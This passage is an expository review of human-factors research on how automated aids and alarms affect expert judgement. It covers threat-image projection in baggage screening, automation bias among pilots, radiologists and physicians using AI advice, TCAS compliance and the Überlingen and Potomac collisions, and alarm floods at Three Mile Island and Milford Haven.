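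According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe's group tested seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, in the laboratory. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, in Scientific American, describes a test of this method on airport screeners, who searched five sets of bags. Threats were rare in all but the fourth set. The screeners were better at finding them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

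Becker and colleagues mixed the extra targets into the task, which is closer to how threat image projection works. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 known targets with feedback to 250 ordinary displays raised the overall prevalence to 25%. The students found more of the ordinary targets and raised no more false alarms.

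The benefit depended on what the extra targets looked like. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra targets were of one letter, detection of that letter improved most, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because the extra targets drew people's eyes to objects shaped like the letter they had seen most often, without making them inspect more objects. In a fourth experiment, extra targets helped even without feedback, provided they were of the frequent letter.

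This is a serious limitation for airports, where threats vary much more than two letters do. At the airport that Huegli and colleagues studied, about half the projected items were bombs and the rest were split equally between guns and knives. A screener might get better at finding familiar pistols but not unusual weapons. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied library could teach people to look for weapons in general. Their extra targets also appeared much more often than projected threats do, so the benefit at a checkpoint could be smaller.

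The field evidence is encouraging but hard to assess. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made their work more engaging. But the adopting airports may have differed in other ways, such as training, and outsiders cannot easily check because the system's performance data are classified. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

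Projected threats also let employers regularly measure how many targets each screener finds, which real threats are too rare to allow. American screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Fox News (2015) reported that 501 of the 830 security officers at Orlando's airport failed the test in one June. A spokesman for the Transportation Security Administration, which employs them, called the result an anomaly and said that scores had improved in July. The agency did not always have the data to investigate such patterns. The GAO (2016), the US Congress's audit office, recommended that it collect complete results from its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally.

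## How an aid's errors change an expert's judgement

An expert can study a case carefully and still reach the wrong verdict because of an aid's error. A radiologist may notice a faint shadow on a mammogram but dismiss it because the software left it unmarked, or a pilot may shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. This problem is called automation bias. In their paper of that name, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) define it as using automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement", in place of seeking out information and thinking it through.

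Automation bias leads to two types of mistake. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt, and a commission error is acting on a wrong prompt. Missing a failure while busy with other tasks is also an omission error, but an aid can mislead people even when judging the case is their only task.

### Three proposed causes

Parasuraman and Manzey discuss three possible causes in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Following an aid takes less effort than comparing several sources of evidence. People may also see the aid as an authority whose analysis is better than their own. Finally, they may feel that the aid shares responsibility for the decision and try less hard, as people often do in groups. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than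 twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If people follow aids to save effort, they should make fewer mistakes when the other evidence is already in front of them. If they defer to the aid's authority, they should often follow it even then. If they feel less responsible, their behaviour should depend on who has to answer for the result.

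### Pilots and engine warnings

In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani tested flight crews in a simulated emergency where they had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged. An electronic checklist pointed to one engine, while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist. The problem was hard even without misleading automation, so the electronic checklist explains about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

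In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. During simulated flights, the automation failed in ways the pilots could have noticed by checking other displays. They missed 55% of the failures for which they got no prompt. Every pilot also shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although no other instrument showed a fire. Afterwards, 67% recalled other signs of fire, though there had been none.

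The pilots may have acted without checking the instruments and formed these false memories later, or they may have looked at the instruments and seen what they expected. A rule requiring pilots to check would help only in the first case. The 55% figure is also hard to interpret because no pilots flew the same scenarios without automation.

Skitka and colleagues added that comparison in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulation in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

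| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events. The aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. The aided students still did better overall, because the aid was right about most events.

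Too much faith in the aid does not easily explain these results. The students guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when in fact 94% were. They also knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who compared the two had a clear reason to follow the gauges.

To find out whether people fail to look at other evidence or look and discount it, Skitka had 70 other students read about an emergency in which a flight computer reported that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student read 18 versions, which stated how reliable each source was, and chose which engine to shut down in each. Most followed the more reliable source, and on average they had no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people do not check the other evidence, which supports the explanation based on effort.

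This conclusion is limited because the students had no other work and nothing depended on their choices. The average also combined two groups, one that favoured the computer and one that favoured the gauges, so some people may give automation extra weight even when they have all the evidence.

### Does sharing responsibility matter?

In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors. This feeling correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. However, the students reported the feeling after the session, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may just have been describing what they had done.

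Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, both students were responsible for monitoring, but one flew while the other worked on multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. A second person could have noticed more but also made both people less careful, and these effects may have cancelled out.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, directly varied how responsibility was allocated. They analysed results from 96 licensed physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from the language model GPT-5.2 and could then change their diagnoses. One group read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally, another read that physicians bore all of it, and a control group read neither statement.

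The physicians with equal responsibility diagnosed 49.6% of cases correctly, compared with 59.2% in the control group. With only 24 physicians in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The confidence of physicians with equal responsibility also matched their accuracy significantly less well, with an average gap of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for the controls. Physicians with full responsibility did not differ significantly from the controls on either measure. These results fit the idea that sharing responsibility makes people less careful, but Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. They also reported accuracy for all the advice together, so the lower score may not have come from accepting wrong answers.

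### Wrong diagnoses and wrong commands

An aid may do more harm when it tells people what to do than when it only describes the situation. Sarter and Schroeder tested this in 2001 with simulated aircraft icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a loss of control but require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the problem worse.

Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display that gave commands for how to respond. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots who used them performed worse than pilots with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. This comparison with unaided pilots is stronger evidence of harm than a comparison between accurate and inaccurate advice.

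The difference between the two displays is less certain. McGuirl and Sarter did not reproduce it in a later experiment with a similar icing task, published in 2006. Groups of nine are also small for comparing two displays. Commands could plausibly be riskier because the pilot has to work back from the action to the diagnosis before checking it.

### Cancers without a mark

Radiologists have to look at a mammogram to interpret it, so failing to look at the evidence can't fully explain their errors. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied software that marks suspicious areas. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output, and 19 others examined the same sets without it. Half of the sets contained cancer. The researchers chose the sets so that the software's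 output was wrong for half of the cancers, a much higher share than usual.

Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, readers working without it detected 46%, while readers using it detected only 21%. Those using it seem to have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that a patient was healthy, although the software was meant to draw attention to areas they might have overlooked.

The researchers ran the unaided part later to explain unexpected results from the first part. They did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the unaided readers may have been better to begin with. However, the gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, which a general difference in skill would not obviously explain.

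Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which the same 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without software. For the 44 less accurate readers, the software raised the detection rate for easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most accurate readers, it lowered the detection rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The size of that loss is uncertain, because six is a small group and the researchers grouped the readers and cancers after seeing the results. Still, an average across all readers can hide a loss among the best ones.

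Most other evidence suggests that experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

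| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table does not include the radiologists' accuracy without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists could have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The 60-point difference between the columns would then overstate the harm from wrong suggestions by half.

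*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports another experiment, in which participants diagnosed X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after they saw the output when the AI was right, and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. The losses may have been smaller than in Dratsch's experiment because participants had already committed to an answer.

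The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. This can be true even if the best readers' accuracy sometimes falls the most. When a cancer is so difficult that most readers would miss it anyway, incorrect advice from the software can do little to worsen their performance, but it can mislead a reader who would have found the cancer.

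### A mark in the wrong place

A wrong mark can also distract people from a target elsewhere. In a 2005 experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searched greyscale X-ray images of baggage for knives. They missed most of the knives when the aid marked the wrong part of the image. Huegli and colleagues wanted to know whether professional screeners would have the same problem with realistic colour images and a detector designed for a different threat.

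One experiment tested 112 screeners at an international airport. The analysis excluded seven who had unusually low detection rates and six who did not finish, leaving 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to examine each of 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame on 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and wrongly drew frames on 32 of the other 470 images, a false alarm rate of 7%. The screeners were in three groups, which differed only in the location of these wrong frames.

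| Group | Wrong frames on harmless bags | Wrong frames on bags with a gun | Wrong frames on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The screeners knew the detector's hit and false alarm rates, had been warned about miscues, and had completed 66 practice images with feedback. Those in the two groups with miscues still missed more knives than those whose detector gave only false alarms, by about eight percentage points. Guns were easier to find, and only the group with both miscues and false alarms missed significantly more of them, but Huegli and colleagues base their conclusion on the knives.

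The screeners did not blindly follow the detector. They reported a target much more often when a frame was right than when it was wrong. They also found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the detector marked only 75%. Even if they accepted every correct frame, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed. The type of error made no significant difference to how many bombs they found, how fast they responded or how many harmless bags they reported.

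A screener can therefore reject a wrong frame and still miss the knife. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead people to stop searching too early. In other search tasks, people who have found one object often miss a second, especially if it looks different from the first. But the researchers did not track the screeners' eyes, so they can't tell whether the screeners failed to look at the knives or looked without recognising them.

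The eight-point difference is across all the knives, but in the group that saw only miscues, just half the knives came with one. If miscues did harm only in those images, screeners found about 16 points fewer of the knives in them. The loss was similar in the group that saw both kinds of error, although only a quarter of the knives there came with a miscue. This may be chance, but miscues might also affect how people search images without one. Another explanation, from Huegli and colleagues, is that screeners who saw only miscues could learn that a wrong frame meant they should look elsewhere, while in the mixed group a wrong frame was just as likely to be on a harmless bag.

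At a real checkpoint, miscues would affect fewer of the knives. At current detectors' false alarm rates, 6% to 20% of bags with knives would contain a miscue, assuming that false alarms are equally common in bags with and without knives. If detection fell by 16 percentage points in those bags, overall knife detection would fall by only about one to three points, though each miscue may do more harm when knives are as rare as they are at real checkpoints.

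The group with only false alarms is a useful comparison because none of its knife images contained a frame. But every screener used the detector throughout, so the study does not show how many knives they would have found without it. Removing the seven weakest performers may also have made the effect look smaller, if miscues misled them more than the others.

### Physicians and faulty AI advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose and often explain it, which could make their mistakes more persuasive than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained no errors,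 while the researchers had inserted serious errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians whose advice contained errors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the model, so the average probably understates the effect on those who did. The trial shows that a course on AI does not make physicians immune to bad advice, but it had no unaided group, so it does not show that they would have done better alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 physicians, which also lacked an unaided group because it gave both groups faulty advice to test a remedy.

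An earlier experiment did measure how clinicians performed without advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from a baseline of 73% to 61.7% when a team led by Jabbour showed them predictions from AI models with deliberate, systematic biases. Explaining the predictions raised accuracy only to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. This is good evidence that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are without advice, although few hospitals would knowingly use models that biased.

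Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied errors that an AI assistant made on its own. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. The assistant listened to each consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the researchers randomly chose whether the physician could see them. This let the researchers check how often physicians made the same mistakes as the assistant without its influence.

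| | Assistant visible | Assistant hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 140 | 120 |
| Consultations in which its main suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (56.9%) | 19 (40.4%) |

The assistant probably did not cause all 29 matching errors, because physicians who could not see it reached the same wrong diagnosis about 40% of the time, presumably because some cases misled both. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Physicians who could see the assistant were more likely to include the correct diagnosis among their answers. The assistant's manufacturer is listed among the authors' affiliations, which is a reason to look for independent replication.

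Another large randomised experiment also left the AI's own errors uncorrected. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some radiologists worked without help and others received advice from GPT-4. The model's diagnoses were right in 75% of cases when it gave little or no explanation. Radiologists who received these answers were five percentage points more accurate than those without help, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who received a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 points more accurate.

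Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists spot errors, but the model was also slightly more accurate when it gave its reasoning (right in 80% of cases). The averages combine right and wrong advice, so errors may have misled some radiologists while correct advice helped more of them. The result is compatible with Jabbour's finding, because explanations can help people use a mostly accurate model and still fail to protect them from a deliberately biased one.

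### When a changed answer is the aid's fault

Even when a study records answers before and after advice, researchers can attribute mistakes to an aid that did not cause them. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments by ear specialists and trainees. After seeing an AI's suggestions, they corrected 384 errors but also replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

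The AI had disagreed with the original diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, the clinician changed a correct answer even though the AI had agreed with it. People who look again at a difficult image sometimes change their minds for the worse, with or without an aid. To separate such changes from the AI's influence, researchers would need a group that looked again without advice.

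The frequency of errors also affects what an experiment can show. Alberdi and colleagues used a set of cases in which the software got half of the cancers wrong, and Dratsch's simulated system was wrong in 30% of the later cases. People who see so many errors may become more careful. Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners could hardly become complacent when only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were right. If an aid rarely fails, people may be more likely to accept each error, but there will be fewer errors. These experiments can therefore show that bad advice misleads experts, but not how many patients or bags it affects in ordinary work.

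Field trials have more realistic error rates but usually can't identify every error. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier trained to distinguish these physicians' clinical notes from those of physicians without PreA did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, but the test would not reveal a physician who accepted an occasional wrong diagnosis, since one changed judgement could leave the notes as a whole looking much the same.

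## Warnings in aircraft, air traffic control and industrial control rooms

A pilot who hears a collision warning has only seconds to respond, whereas a physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually take a few minutes to reconsider. Airlines therefore tell pilots to obey certain warnings without checking them. Air traffic controllers must judge each alert themselves. An operator in a chemical plant may have time to investigate one alarm but not the dozens that arrive with it, so process plants try to reduce the number of alarms.

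### Commands that leave no time to check

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. From these replies, TCAS calculates how quickly the aircraft are converging and when they will be closest. It issues a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This is a command, such as to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their commands so that the aircraft do not head for the same altitude.

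Terrain warning systems also issue commands based on predictions. Modern ones compare the aircraft's position and flight path with a map of the ground ahead. SKYbrary's *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)* distinguishes a soft alert, which calls for a prompt review of the flight path, from a hard warning such as "pull up", which requires immediate action. *Assessment of pilot response to EGPWS guidance material*, from the airline trade association IATA, advises crews flying at night or in cloud to act immediately on soft alerts too, because they cannot check the terrain by eye.

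Immediate obedience makes sense because a needless climb does so little harm compared with a collision. If a collision is a million times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, a crew that cannot check should obey any command with a positive predictive value (PPV) above about one in a million. Checking could avoid some needless manoeuvres, but it uses up the time in which a manoeuvre would work.

Looking out of the window is also a poor check. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long argued that pilots cannot overcome the limits of human vision by trying harder. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites a model based on test flights, in which two aircraft close at 120 knots in daylight. The chance that a pilot without an alert has seen the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before the collision. An aircraft on a collision course barely moves across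 the windscreen, so it attracts little attention.

Pilots also have reason to obey TCAS commands because the system coordinates them between aircraft. When it commands one crew to climb and the other to descend, each manoeuvre relies on the other crew not doing the opposite of its own command. A pilot who decides independently can therefore make a correct command dangerous for both aircraft.

### The collision over Überlingen

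On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the traffic from two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians were working on the radar system, so the controllers' visual conflict alert was unavailable.

The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the command to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

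The German investigators found that an audible conflict alert had sounded in the control centre 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there had heard it. The controller could not see what TCAS had commanded, so he did not know that his second instruction to descend contradicted it.

The Tupolev's descent, which the controller had instructed, would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. The investigators blamed the Tupolev crew's response and the controller's late action, but also found that international rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about which source took priority.

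The rules now give TCAS priority. IATA tells crews to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to inform the controller. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, also says pilots must obey them immediately. A clear priority helps even when the controller would have chosen an equally good manoeuvre, because it lets each crew predict what the other will do.

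### How often pilots obey

Crews seldom receive resolution advisories. Radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial advisories, or about one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years. False alarms are therefore probably too rare to reduce compliance, but pilots also get almost no practice responding to advisories outside a simulator.

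Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, analysed these recordings for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency. They scored the responses to commands that lasted at least eight seconds, using two methods. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the command required. The other method allowed the pilot five seconds to react and accounted for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

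| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend, strict | Climb or descend, with allowance | Level off, strict | Level off, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 24% | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| Too weak or none | 61% | 62% | 11% | 32% |
| Opposite direction | 12% | 3% | 42% | under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

By the strict method, pilots followed 38% of commands overall, and 34% of responses were "opposite". By the other method, the figures were 55% and 1%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from IFALPA and IFATCA, the international associations of pilots and controllers, repeated the 34% figure and warned that these crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction, although most had probably just levelled off late.

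For example, suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to level off. If the pilot reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at the expected rate, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds after the instruction. The strict method can count this as an opposite response even though the pilot has met the standard. IATA now recommends that airlines that monitor their crews use the method with the allowance.

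The allowance does not explain the poor response to commands to climb or descend. Of 38 aircraft that were flying level when they received such a command, 24 showed no response after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski found that weak responses were common at high altitude as well as low, but they did not study the pilots' reasons. Pilots who ignore a command because they can see the other aircraft should do so mainly at low altitude, where aircraft approach each other more slowly, so this probably does not fully explain the weak responses. The timing of individual responses is uncertain because the radar data updated only every four seconds.

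Compliance seems to increase the distance between aircraft, though the samples are tiny. Among close encounters with a command to descend, the average vertical gap was 393 feet in the five cases where pilots followed it and 250 feet in the nine where they did not respond. In a separate review of 90 losses of separation, EUROCONTROL found that a crew had failed to follow a resolution advisory in two of the seven most serious cases.

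A crew can also rely on protection it does not have. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 1.4% had no working TCAS for more than five minutes, and another 0.6% operated in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no commands. Surrounding traffic still appears on the display in that mode, so pilots may not notice the wrong setting.

There is less evidence on terrain warnings. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes a UK Civil Aviation Authority study of flight data from 2005 and 2006, in which only 12 of 54 hard warnings were genuine, a PPV of 22%. The article also gives a ratio of seven false or nuisance warnings to each genuine one, which would be a PPV of about 12%. Crews should still obey the warnings at either figure, because a crash is far more than seven times as bad as a needless climb.

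The authority feared that so many false warnings would slow pilots down, and earlier research had found that pilots often delayed. However, Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reported that the most common response time was two seconds for every type of alert. Both findings can be true, because the most common response time can be short even if a substantial minority of pilots hesitate. The earlier study of false fire warnings showed that pilots in simulators may also obey warnings too readily, so a rule of immediate obedience suits only warnings for which a needless response is safe.

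### Alerts that a controller must judge

Controllers have their own warning, the short-term conflict alert, which usually covers only the next minute or two. Unlike TCAS, it does not specify a manoeuvre. The controller has to work out whether the conflict is real, decide what to do and radio the pilots, who then have to respond.

Controllers receive nuisance alerts as well as false alerts. A nuisance alert meets the software's criteria but gives no useful information, for example because a pilot has already agreed to turn. Better position data can reduce false alerts, but preventing nuisance alerts would also require data on what the controller and pilots intend.

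In the West African airspace where experts judged 313 of 315 alerts false, most of the false alerts came from problems that better data could fix. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* traces 258 of them to duplicate tracks. The system combined radar positions with positions broadcast by the aircraft, and when the two did not match, it treated one aircraft as two and warned of a collision between them. Of these 258 alerts, 229 involved only one real aircraft and 29 involved none. The other 55 false alerts involved pairs of aircraft that were far enough apart. Some of these occurred because controllers had deleted a departing flight's record before it left the airspace.

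The system produced 315 alerts in 11 months, about one a day, so the number of alerts was not the main burden. Only two were real, a positive predictive value of 0.6%. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply suppressed it. These answers were self-reported, and the study did not measure how quickly controllers responded. It recorded no incidents, perhaps because controllers had other, more accurate tools that warned them of conflicts earlier.

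If engineers eliminated every alert caused by duplicate tracks, 57 alerts would remain, two of them real. The positive predictive value would rise sixfold, but only to 3.5%. In the American study of 497 alerts, by contrast, about half were true.

### The 2025 collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter crew had said they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, a procedure called visual separation. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, work that two controllers could have shared.

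The conflict alert sounded about 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was talking to another helicopter. About six seconds later, he asked the Army helicopter's crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the crew pressed a microphone switch at the same moment, which blocked much of the instruction, so the crew did not receive it. They said they had an aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation. The controller approved this and turned to another aircraft.

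The controller's six-second response was not slow for someone in the middle of a radio call. The NTSB cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect various abnormal events. The more serious problem was that, after noticing the danger, he did not give the safety alert the rules called for, which would have included the other aircraft's position and, if possible, a command such as an immediate turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that such an alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision.

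Frequent alerts may have influenced the response. Tower staff said conflict alerts were "pretty common" and often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths or continued after a controller had resolved the conflict. Radar data for the last 18 minutes showed five alerts. The alert looked and sounded the same whichever of three detection methods had triggered it, so the controller had to judge its urgency from other information.

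But the investigation did not establish that false alarms had taught this controller to ignore the alert. He responded to the situation, and recalled noticing the conflict during a visual scan. The NTSB gave more weight to his workload and to his expectation that the helicopter would keep clear, as its crew had promised. That promise offered an explanation for the conflict alert, and because visual separation had worked many times before, such alerts were normally harmless.

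The NTSB recommended alerts that distinguish severe conflicts from minor ones, expecting them to improve reaction times. Such alerts might also have prompted a firmer instruction, although nobody has tested that in the conditions of the accident. TCAS could not compensate, because it does not issue resolution advisories so close to the ground. The alert was only a small part of the case, and the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) emphasises failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management.

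### When one fault sets off hundreds of alarms

Equipment in an industrial plant is so closely connected that one fault can trigger many alarms. If a pump stops, it can set off alarms for low flow, a low level in a tank downstream and a high level in a tank upstream. Each alarm may be true, but together they can make the original fault harder to find. A sudden rush of more alarms than an operator can assess is called an alarm flood.

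On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The alarm printer later fell more than two and a half hours behind. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave no useful information.

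A light on the control panel also misled the operators, who took it to mean that the valve had closed. It showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve should have suggested a leak, but the operators discounted them because the valve had already been leaking slightly for some time. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but would not have corrected the light.

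A similar combination contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. After a lightning storm disrupted the plant, operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut but appeared as open on the control system. The excess liquid eventually reached the system that burns off waste gas, where it broke a pipe and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people.

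The UK Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. Designers had given high priority to 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms, so the priority labels could hardly help the operators decide which to handle first. An alarm for a dangerously high liquid level had appeared about 25 minutes before the explosion, but the operators did not notice it among the others.

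Both accidents could have happened even if the operators had trusted their alarms. At the rate recorded at Milford Haven, two operators who believed every alarm and divided them equally would have had less than five seconds to read each one, find its cause and act. Cry-wolf experiments usually present alarms one at a time, so they do not reproduce this problem.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

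For a survey commissioned by the Health and Safety Executive and published in 1998, Bransby and Jenkinson visited control rooms and asked operators about their alarms. The survey informed EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by an association of industrial equipment users. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 later adopted limits similar to the guide's. These limits all apply to each operator rather than to the whole plant.

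| Measure for one operator | Probably acceptable | Highest manageable level |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| Average alarms per hour | 6 | 12 |
| Average alarms per day | about 150 | about 300 |

The standards also treat more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and recommend that floods occupy less than about 1% of the time. EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as likely to make operators stop using the alarm system. At Milford Haven, the two operators would each have faced the equivalent of about 125 alarms in ten minutes even if they had divided them perfectly.

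The limits reflect surveys, industry experience and estimates of how long a response takes. An operator has to notice the alarm, find the relevant display, work out the cause, act, and check that the action worked. Two alarms in ten minutes take up all of the operator's time if each response takes five minutes, but only a fifth of it if each takes one minute. The limits are therefore rough guides to workload, and meeting them does not prove that a particular control room is safe.

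An average alarm rate can also hide floods. An operator who receives 100 alarms in ten minutes and 44 during the rest of the day averages one every ten minutes, which meets the target. The standards therefore measure peaks as well. A low average could even make a flood harder to handle, because the operator would have little practice with busy periods.

### Deciding which alarms should exist

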